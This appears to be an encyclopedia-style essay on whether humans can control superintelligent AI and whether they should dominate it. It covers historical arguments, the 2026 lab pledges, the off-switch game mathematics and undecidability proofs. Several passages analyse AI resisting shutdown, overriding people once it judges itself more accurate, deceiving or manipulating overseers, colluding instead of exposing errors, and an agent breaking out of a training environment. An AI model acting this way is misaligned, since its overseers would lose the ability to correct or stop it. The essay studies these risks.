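# Can humans control AI that is more intelligent than they are, and should they try to dominate it?

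## Background: superintelligence, control, dominance and domination

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every field. Machines have long beaten people at specific tasks, first arithmetic and later chess, but people still decided what the machines were for and could switch them off. A superintelligent system would also be better than its makers at planning, persuasion, engineering and designing further AI systems. If a government asked such a system how to run the national electricity grid, it might receive a plan that worked in every trial but that no engineer could fully understand. Officials could adopt the plan on trust, reject it and live with a worse grid, or ask a second system that they understood no better. Each choice would put them in a different relation to the machine, and computer scientists and philosophers disagree about what that relation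 could be and what it should be.

### The definition, and how near it is

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to spread the word "superintelligence" in its current sense, with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage (2015), reviewing the book, described a superintelligence as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. The breadth of this description matters because intelligence is probably not a single quantity. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that Bostrom seems to treat it as one, which would mean that any two minds could be ranked by intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, points out that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember, so neither ranks above the other. He concludes that there will be no single moment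 at which AI passes human intelligence.

Most of this objection does not apply to the definition, which requires no common scale, only that a system be far ahead of people in field after field. But the objection does mean that questions about control could arise well before a system is superintelligent, since it could be far ahead of people at writing software or at persuading them while lagging elsewhere.

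Researchers disagree about how near superintelligence is. The median estimates in the expert surveys that Bostrom collected were a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine could do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and a 75% chance of superintelligence within another thirty years. As of December 2026, many of the people who build the leading systems talk about superintelligence arriving within years, while others still expect it to take a decade or more. Some doubt that there is any path to it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed podcast interviews about AI risk and found ten speakers who saw no credible near-term route to superintelligence, though the interviews go back to 2018 and speakers in the older ones were describing a different technology.

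### From Butler to Good

The worry that machines could come to dominate people is older than the computer. *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler published in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in June 1863, applied the new theory of evolution to watches and steam engines. Butler wrote that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and that their usefulness to people played the role of natural selection. He concluded that people were creating their own successors, and that man would eventually be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He supposed that this might be quite comfortable, because people generally treat their animals kindly and machines would have reason to do the same, since they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. Yet he closed by calling for war to the death against every machine, and added that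 if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

The letter is at least half a joke, but its argument for kindness is serious and has a major weakness. The machines are kind because they need human labour, and Butler conceded that they might one day reproduce without it. He gives no reason in the letter why they would stay kind if they no longer needed humans.

Russell quotes a 1951 lecture in Manchester by Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science. Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In a radio talk the same year, he allowed that people might keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he thought that humans would still feel greatly humbled as a species.

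The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, gave an argument for the prediction in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

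The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who repeat Good's argument often drop the proviso. The proviso is odd, because the machine itself was to supply the method of control, so it would have to be docile before anyone knew how to keep it that way. Good was nonetheless hopeful at the time, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat later obtained from Good's assistant, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". His reason was that international competition would keep anyone from preventing a takeover by machines.

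Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence. In an essay reproduced by The Decoder, Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

### The gorilla problem and the control problem

Comparisons with animals have stayed central to the discussion, and the best known is the gorilla problem. Campanella (2024) explains it by going back around ten million years, when the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise, by chance, to the lineage that led to humans. The two species still share almost 98% of their genes. Humans are physically weaker but developed much bigger brains, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on human decisions than on what gorillas do. People who build a machine more intelligent than themselves may be putting themselves in the gorillas' position.

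The comparison with gorillas shows that a gap in intelligence can be enough to make one species dependent on another, without any advantage in strength. It does not show, as people sometimes infer, that the makers of a new intelligence have no say in the result, because gorillas did not design humans or choose what humans would want. People cleared the forests where gorillas lived because they wanted timber and farmland, not to win a struggle for rank.

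The Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew the same distinction for AI. It argued that the danger was indifference, because human survival requires scarce resources that a machine could use for other purposes. Acquiring resources is the standard example of an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps with many other goals. The institute dismissed as science fiction the idea of machines that resent their "low tribal status" as a primate might.

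Bostrom calls the difficulty of staying safe beside such a system the control problem. Müller distinguishes a narrow sense, how humans can remain in control of an AI system once it is superintelligent, from a wide sense, how to make sure that the system turns out to be good by human standards. Many researchers call the wide problem value alignment, where alignment means the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want or value. Someone could solve either problem without the other. A system with bad aims in a sealed building with a reliable off switch is controlled but not aligned, while a benevolent system that nobody can stop is aligned but not controlled. Alignment also takes more than a machine doing what people tell it, which Müller illustrates with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

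Russell describes the narrow problem as retaining power, forever, over entities far more powerful than ourselves. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. On that definition the task looks almost contradictory, because two parties who want incompatible things cannot both have power over the outcome, and the machine is assumed to have more of it. Russell proposes to avoid this conflict by building machines that are uncertain about what people really want and that defer to them for that reason. It is unclear whether this would give people control over the machine or make control unnecessary, and much of the dispute depends on which of these goals one thinks people should pursue.

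### Can, may, and whether to ask

Discussions of the control problem tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether humans can control a superintelligent system, which is a question for engineering and perhaps for mathematics. The second is whether it is morally permissible to do so. This question doesn't arise for a hammer, but it would for a system with moral status, meaning one that counts morally for its own sake and so can be wronged. Showing that the controls work would not answer it. The third is whether control is the right thing to ask about. Someone who wants a good future for people may value control only as a means to it, or may think the word implies a relationship of ruler and ruled that does not fit.

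Public argument is mostly about whether control is possible. Koçak and colleagues used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk into premises, classifying each as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal belief or a value judgement. They then compared about 7,500 pairs of conflicting conclusions about extinction risk and looked for the premises at the root of each conflict. Causal beliefs made up 40% of these root premises and forecasts 26%. Value judgements made up 11%, less than their share of all premises.

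The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree that human extinction is unacceptable. LeCun expects advanced AI to arrive gradually, with good systems defending people against bad ones, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

The finding is narrow because the guests were arguing about how to avoid extinction. Hardly anyone favours extinction, so they were almost certain to agree about values. The debate gave them little occasion to disagree about the separate question of whether it would be right to hold a more capable mind in permanent subjection.

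### Four terms that come apart

Control over a system is the ability to make it do what one wants, and to correct or stop it. Being in control means being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which does not require control over any particular system. A commuter on a train cannot steer, brake or choose the route, but she is in control to the extent that she gets to work at nine every morning. A driver lost in fog has control over his car but is not in control, because he does not know how to get home.

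Dominance is a term from the study of animals, where it means priority over others in one's group in contests for food, mates or space. The top hen eats first at the trough because the others move aside, but that is all her rank gets her. The farmer has no place in the pecking order because he isn't competing for the grain, yet he has far more control over every bird than the top hen has over any of them.

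Domination, as distinct from dominance, is a term from republican political philosophy, associated mainly with Philip Pettit. A person is dominated when they are subject to a power that can interfere in their choices at will, whether or not it does. A tenant whose landlord can evict her on a whim is dominated even if he is fond of her and has never raised the rent, because she still has to keep his goodwill.

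Under these definitions, the older scenarios differ from one another. The contented humans in Butler's letter live under domination, like the tenant, however kindly the machines treat them. In Turing's example of the power switch, people keep control over the machines but still feel humbled because they are no longer the most intelligent. If a superintelligence reliably gave people whatever they asked for but could stop whenever it chose, they would control their lives in the commuter's sense for as long as it continued. They would also be under its domination the whole time, even without any contest for rank.

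Humans can also dominate AI. If an AI system had moral status and choices of its own, owners with the power to delete or retrain it at will would dominate it, even if they never used that power.

The Next Web reports that Russell asked whether humans can maintain their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. The question needs a separate answer for each. Supremacy is a position relative to others, while autonomy is closer to being in control. The commuter has a fair amount of autonomy without being supreme over anything.

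### Five views

On the command view, humans can and must keep superintelligent systems under their direction through oversight, which means checking a system's work and conduct with the power to correct them. On the impossibility view, a weaker party cannot command a much stronger one for long. Some defenders of this view cite requisite variety, the cybernetician Ross Ashby's principle that a controller needs enough different responses to meet the disturbances it faces. Supporters of the care view give up on obedience and aim for systems that look after people, somewhat as good parents look after children who could never overrule them. Those who reject the dominance frame hold that humans inherited the struggle for dominance from primate life and misapply it to machines with no such history. Supporters of the partnership view hold that people and AI systems should deal with each other as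 parties that both have claims, in the hope of something like mutualism, the biological term for a lasting relationship between two kinds of organism that benefits both.

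## The view that humans can and must stay in command

By late 2026 several of the companies trying to build superintelligence had publicly adopted the view that humans must stay in command. In early November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", and that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress. According to Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future*, he had told the United Nations Security Council in September that developers should not train a system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control. Two weeks after the post he told the New York Times that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* reports that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,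 agree that handing over control would be a "terrible idea" but differ on the risks and safeguards.

### The companies' commitments

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman made a proposal to the other leading laboratories. They gave human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future to do so.

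Altman and Brockman don't think that solving alignment would be enough to keep people in control. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They therefore argue that people should build only what they can command, which is a more modest position than claiming that people could command any superintelligence, however capable.

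O'Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, called Altman's earlier post incoherent because it assumed that people could build superintelligence and still keep control. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the proposal of 30 November, since a laboratory that honoured it would stop if the assumption proved false. O'Shei's other complaint is harder to answer. Altman had opposed a future in which people only perform tasks that AI systems decide to reward, and O'Shei replied that software already determines which tasks are rewarded. A programmer who refuses to use AI coding tools will lose her job because colleagues who use them will outcompete her. She has lost some control over her own life through ordinary competition, even though no AI system disobeyed anyone, and a limit on future systems would not restore it.

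Altman and Brockman also give little detail on how a limit would work. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Faisal notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the measure a week earlier and concedes that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses what models gain by reasoning step by step. OpenAI also calculates its published figures on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them. A bigger problem is that Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still follow what a model is doing, which perplexity doesn't measure.

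Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that borrows the proposal's title, took it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI says that in September it halted work on its strongest models for a time after one of its agents broke out of a closed training environment, and that it lost ground to competitors as a result. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart.

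Microsoft made a similar commitment earlier. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability. A month later Mustafa Suleyman, the head of the superintelligence team, said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) that Microsoft would stop developing any system with "the potential to run away from us". In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft is 37 pages long and will guide the development of models from 2027.

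Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways that humans can understand, and must count any breach of the code as a failure. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) links this last rule to the worry that AI can go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. If a model can meet a deadline only by switching off a security check, Microsoft wants it to miss the deadline.

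In October Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared advanced models to powerful insiders in a company, who might make mistakes or come under someone else's influence. He argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop one in the middle of a task. Banks already take similar precautions with their own staff, requiring two signatures for a large transfer because they can't be sure who is honest. On this view, staying in command is a precaution people take whether or not they believe a system is aligned. The comparison also assumes that the insider is not much cleverer than the people who designed the precautions.

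### Why insist on it

The main reason to insist on command is that people make mistakes about the systems they build. Developers train a modern system rather than writing its aims into it line by line. They then infer its aims from how it behaves in tests, and they may infer wrongly. As long as people can correct or stop the system, they can usually recover from such an error. If they give up that power, they must already be right about the system and about any systems it goes on to build. Someone who believes a benevolent machine would govern better than people might still refuse to hand over control, on the grounds that nobody can yet distinguish such a machine from one that merely does well in tests.

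Altman and Brockman also appeal to freedom, a reason that would apply even if everyone knew the machine to be benevolent. Like the tenant with the kindly landlord, people would live under the machine's domination, however well it treated them, unless they had a real power to stop it.

Whether people can stay in command of AI depends partly on how much control they need, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks they may need less than pessimists suppose. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argues that an AI with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". It would not have to share human values fully or behave well in every imaginable situation. Developers would need enough control over its motivations, and over the options open to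 it, to use its labour safely, and they would put much of that labour into making the next generation of AI safe.

This is probably the most promising form of the command view, because it doesn't require people to take charge of a vastly superior mind in one step. But every step has to work. If developers had a 95% chance of getting each generation right, and the chances were independent, they would have about a 60% chance of getting all ten of the first ten generations right. The chance of success at each step might rise as the systems helped more with the research, or fall as the research became harder for people to check.

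### Leaders and their staff

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that the whole difficulty is less novel than it looks. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024 he said that everyone would be the boss of a staff of extremely smart virtual people. They should feel no more threatened by this, he said, than a manager does when some of the staff are more intelligent than the manager, and he added that he had a lot of experience of that situation himself. LeCun is right that authority doesn't require superior intelligence. Presidents direct physicists and generals, and the owner of a hospital may know no medicine. (He also holds that a smart machine need not want to take over, which he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a 2019 essay.)

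But leaders rely partly on the law to manage clever subordinates. Fear of prison helps deter an accountant from stealing from her employer. A court can fine the company that runs an AI system, which gives the company a reason to be careful, but the court has no obvious way to punish the system itself. The law can only threaten the system with being shut down or retrained, which is a form of dismissal.

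Dismissal works only if the leader can manage without the person dismissed. The Frankish kings of the seventh and eighth centuries lost that ability. Their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, gradually took over the army and the revenues, and in 751 one of them, Pepin, deposed the last king of the dynasty and took the crown. He did not need exceptional intelligence to do so. For generations, the kings had kept the right to give orders but had been unable to replace the man who carried them out. A country that had left its power grid, hospitals and tax system to AI for twenty years would likewise find it very hard to use an off switch, even if the switch worked perfectly.

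Leaders also check experts against one another, and this method seems the most likely to keep working when the gap in ability is large. A health minister who cannot judge one virologist's advice can ask three and press them on the points where they disagree. People could have AI systems check each other in the same way. The method works with virologists because they trained in different places and may gain by exposing each other's mistakes. Copies of the same model would share the same faults, and even quite different systems might gain more by agreeing with each other than by reporting each other's mistakes to a person who understood neither. Experiments on whether a weaker judge can use such disagreements have had mixed results.

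All of these methods rely on the two sides being roughly matched. Even the most brilliant employee has to sleep, can work on only a few things at once, needs other people's help for anything large, and can usually explain a plan well enough for the boss to notice if it is foolish. Detectives catch clever criminals because no criminal is much cleverer than a police force. The comparison with leaders and staff is therefore good support for human command over systems that are somewhat more able than people, or far more able within one field, but much weaker support for command over a system that is ahead of every person and institution in nearly everything.

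### Machines built to submit

LeCun would reply that AI staff would be easier to command than human staff, because employees arrive with ambitions of their own, whereas engineers could build a machine that has no aims except those people give it. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a suitable design. A world model predicts the results of a series of actions, and a cost module scores those results. Engineers fix some of the scoring so that learning cannot change it. The system then searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost and carries them out. Guardrails are added to the search as further costs or constraints, so that the system should never choose a plan that violates one.

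In August 2025 LeCun wrote that submission to humans and empathy should be AI's two main guardrails. He said hardwired objectives would do for machines what instincts do for animals and people. If this worked, AI would lack the desire for power that led Pepin to take the crown.

Submission is hard to hardwire. Engineers can put a fixed limit on the speed of a robot's arm because a sensor can measure speed, but no sensor measures whether a machine is obeying people. The guardrail would need a model of obedience, which engineers would have to train on examples. The search would then favour whatever plan scored best on that model. This might be an obedient plan, but it might also be a plan to deceive the people giving the orders, or to steer them towards orders that were easy to satisfy. A more powerful search would find more of these deceptive or manipulative plans, and protecting the cost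 module from change would not prevent this if the module measured the wrong thing.

LeCun expects engineers to remove such faults gradually, as they did with jet engines. That is reasonable for faults that appear early and do limited damage, but less reassuring when the fault is that a system only appears obedient. The leading systems of 2026 also do not follow his design. Companies train them on text and then on tasks, so their obedience is a learned tendency that may fail in situations unlike those in training.

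### Uncertain machines and the off switch

Stuart Russell thinks a fixed objective is dangerous because people will state it wrongly, and a machine that is certain of it will have a reason to resist correction. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It can't do this if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. Russell would instead give machines the single aim of satisfying human preferences, leave them uncertain about what those preferences are, and let them learn from what people do. If someone reached for the off switch, the machine would take this as evidence that it was about to do something people did not want.

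Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell gave this idea a mathematical form in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U, which is positive if the action would be good for her and negative if it would be bad. She knows U, while the robot knows only how probable each value is. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to let it proceed or switch it off.

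Suppose that she always judges correctly. She allows the action when U is above 0 and stops it when U is below 0, so waiting always yields whichever is larger, U or 0. The expected value of waiting, meaning the average over the robot's probabilities, is E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that does not wait has to make one choice to cover all the possibilities. It will act if the average value of the action is positive and otherwise switch itself off, which yields max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is the difference:

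E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain is never negative, because choosing separately in each case can't be worse than making one choice for all of them. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, and zero if the robot is certain which it is.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. Deferring to a human with perfect judgment has an expected value of 6, because she allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The robot gains 4 by leaving her in control of the off switch, so it does this to serve its own aim. This makes the proposal attractive to anyone who doubts that people could restrain a superior machine by force.

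Real people make mistakes. If she judges correctly with probability p, whether the action is good or bad, she lets a good action through with probability p and a bad one through with probability 1 − p. The good actions contribute 0.6 × 10 × p, or 6p, and the bad ones contribute −4(1 − p), so deferring yields 10p − 4. If she is right 80% of the time, this is 4, still twice the value of acting at once. If she is right 60% of the time, it is 2, so the robot gains nothing by asking, and below 60% it does better by ignoring her.

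### When the machine knows better

The threshold of 0.6 equals the robot's own confidence that the action is good, because whenever the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot leans towards acting, it should defer only if the person is more likely to be right than it is. A robot that is 99% sure will defer only to someone who is right more than 99% of the time. So the reason to defer gets weaker as the machine gets better at judging what is good for people, and a superintelligence would, almost by definition, be better at this than people are. A machine that cared only about human preferences would then override people for their own good.

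This result is weaker when the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. Suppose an action would gain 10 with probability 0.99 and lose 500 with probability 0.01. Acting at once has an expected value of 9.9 − 5 = 4.9. Deferring to a person who is right only 70% of the time has an expected value of 6.93 − 1.5 = 5.43, so even a machine that is 99% confident should defer to a fairly poor judge. But it will do so only if it gives enough weight to the small chance of disaster, and the machine estimates that chance itself.

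Russell thinks machines are sometimes right to disobey. Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that a self-driving car should obey an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not a child who switches on manual driving by accident. If a machine has correctly learned what people want, they lose nothing by their own standards when it disobeys them. The danger is a machine that is certain but wrong about what people want. To avoid this, Russell proposes in *Human Compatible* that machines start with such a broad range of hypotheses about human preferences that they never rule out the true ones.

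This demands a lot of the designers, because the fault that makes a person want to shut a machine down can also make the machine discount her judgement. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out something the person cared about could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Ryan Carey, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), constructed cases in which a mistake in the robot's initial beliefs or reward function led it to ignore a shutdown command. Yudkowsky had already made the general objection that a machine which had learned all it could from people would have no further reason to let them correct it, even if its values were slightly wrong.

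*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which Russell wrote with Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani and others, made a further correction by dropping the assumption that the person can see everything relevant. It showed that the robot may then do best by avoiding shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational, because she is deciding with less information. For example, a car that has detected ice ahead has a reason not to let a passenger who hasn't seen it cancel the braking. Surprisingly, limited communication between the person and the robot can make the robot defer less.

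The off-switch game explains well why a machine might want people to correct it, but it assumes that developers know how to give the machine Russell's aim, and they do not. Even if they did, people would not be fully in command, because the machine would leave a decision to them only when it expected a better result from doing so. Nadella wants a switch that works whatever the insider thinks. Designers could add one to a machine of Russell's kind, but it would matter only when the machine preferred to keep going, and it would have to work against a machine more capable than they are.

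### Doubts inside the laboratories

Some of the people who build AI systems doubt that present methods for controlling them are good enough. Mink, in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, describes a September 2026 essay in which Pachocki argued that methods for aligning and monitoring models were still too weak for laboratories to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards that are now voluntary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, reads him as expecting AI to be improving itself within a few years, and as promising that OpenAI will hold back further scaling unilaterally if necessary, though it cannot deal with the problem alone.

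On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these stronger models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

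Anthropic's point about internal use matters because a model that never reaches the public can still write the code for its successor. Six days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a speed limit on AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to improve later ones. Delays of this length would do little unless researchers were close to finishing the methods that Pachocki found lacking.

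## The view that a superior intelligence cannot be commanded

Some writers think that researchers will never finish those methods, however long the laboratories wait, because people cannot command a mind far superior to their own. The word "cannot" is ambiguous. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) notes that Yudkowsky once distinguished two uses of "impossible". It can mean that a mathematical proof rules something out, or only that the speaker can't see any way to do it. Yudkowsky said he had always used the word in the weaker sense. Yampolskiy and several others want to establish the stronger claim, in quite different ways.

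### Wiener on slaves and speed

Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he compared the owner of an intelligent machine to a slaveholder, who wants a slave intelligent enough to help but also obedient. Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that many clever Greek philosophers must have ruled the actions of the less intelligent Romans who owned them.

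A Greek slave had wishes of his own and a machine may have none, but the argument applies even to a loyal slave. If a Roman who knows nothing about soil or accounts asks his slave whether to buy a vineyard, the slave in effect makes the decision. The Roman could prevent this only by checking everything himself, and he would then lose most of the benefit of owning someone intelligent. The conflict is real but a matter of degree, since Wiener's word "complete" leaves room for a servant who is clever enough to be useful and obedient enough to be safe. The Roman could also sell his slave however much he relied on him, so in the republican sense the slave lived under domination even while he controlled most of what his master did.

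Wiener's argument about speed applies even to machines that are no more intelligent than people. He granted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but they may not do so until long after it has finished its task. Correcting a machine takes information as well as power. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. The trading firm Knight Capital had a similar problem in 2012, when a faulty algorithm lost it $460 million in forty-five minutes, a case that Fox (2024) cites in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Its staff could have stopped trading at any time, but they did not know what was wrong, and one of their attempted repairs made the losses worse.

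The difference in speed could become enormous. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a modern transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. (AI does not think ten million times faster than people, since a single thought may take a vast number of switches.)

But fast machines can have fast safeguards. A circuit breaker cuts the current long before anyone notices a fault, and a cap on total trades would have saved Knight most of its money. People exercise this kind of control beforehand, when they choose the limit. However, a safeguard measures only what its designer thought of. A superintelligent system might do harm that nobody had thought to measure, and the safeguard would have no response to it. Ashby's principle of requisite variety describes this kind of shortage of responses. Wiener wrote that if people can't interrupt a machine once it has started,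 they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want, which is more modest advice than never to build one.

### The halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses a theorem from computer science about the halting problem to argue that perfect containment is impossible. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. This can be very hard. For example, a program could search the whole numbers for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it found one. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to establish that such a program would never stop.

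Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted, making the prediction wrong.

Alfonseca and colleagues then imagine a perfect harm detector, Harm(R, D). It takes any program R and its input D, and it returns "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" if it would not. They also define a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and input I and carries out two steps:

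1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans, a routine that harms people.

T itself harms nobody, because it has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops, and otherwise never reaches HarmHumans. Anyone could then find out whether T stops by applying the harm detector to HaltHarm. Since T can be any program, with any input I, the detector would solve the halting problem, which Turing had shown to be impossible. So no perfect harm detector can exist. If T were the program that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem, the detector would in effect have to prove the theorem before it could declare HaltHarm safe.

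The proof is correct, but intelligence plays no part in it, so it has less to do with superintelligence than the paper's title suggests. HaltHarm is only two steps long, and the same reasoning shows that there can be no perfect test for harmful phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety, and that disaster has not followed. They reasonably doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence, but they do not prove this.

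The theorem also concerns a single test for all possible programs, whereas engineers need to check only the ones they intend to run. This was the main objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They pointed out that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

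One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples has since supported this objection. A busy beaver is a program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before it stops, and no general method can identify busy beavers. When they wrote, nobody knew whether the record-holder among programs with five internal states, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was a busy beaver, because nobody knew whether about 40 others would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every remaining case and proved that it was.

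A checker can also be cautious and pass only the programs it can prove harmless. Turing's result allows this, although it rules out a checker that passes every harmless program and blocks every harmful one. The Linux operating system checks the small programs that users load into its core in this way. It refuses any program that it can't prove will finish and stay within its permitted memory, so it turns away some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues write that people would at best have to accept a small rate of error, but all of a cautious checker's errors can be false alarms. People would then lose the use of whatever the checker can't verify. Alfonseca and colleagues think this would rule out machines capable of helping with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They may be right, but that is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem.

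Alfonseca and colleagues connect the theorem to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program. CSER replies that engineers could build one that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, similarly want engineers to build alignment into a system's architecture, along with a guarantee that the system always halts. Rice's theorem generalises Turing's result to other questions about what programs compute. Fox, who extended Alfonseca and colleagues' methods, found that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether people can decide if a machine is contained or moral.

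In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that restricting a system in this way only moves the problem. He accepts that people could in principle check one fixed, finite system, though the check might take impractically long. But no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. Asking a second AI to supervise the first doesn't help, because the same question arises about the second.

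His argument depends largely on what he means by a general system. He concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped evolving, and he calls every such system narrow. By this definition, a machine that outperformed people in every field would be narrow if its program no longer changed, and most people would be very happy to have such a machine if it were safe.

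The difficulty of defining and predicting harm is a more serious obstacle to verification than uncomputability. In the proof, harm is a routine with a known name that a checker can look for. To tell whether a new AI-designed drug would harm people, a checker would need an accurate model of the human body and a precise definition of harm, and nobody has either.

### Telling a car to stop

Yampolskiy argues that humanity cannot remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence, because every kind of control sacrifices either safety or human control. His example is a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place, such as the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives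 to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes him to a gym because it judges that he would benefit from a workout.

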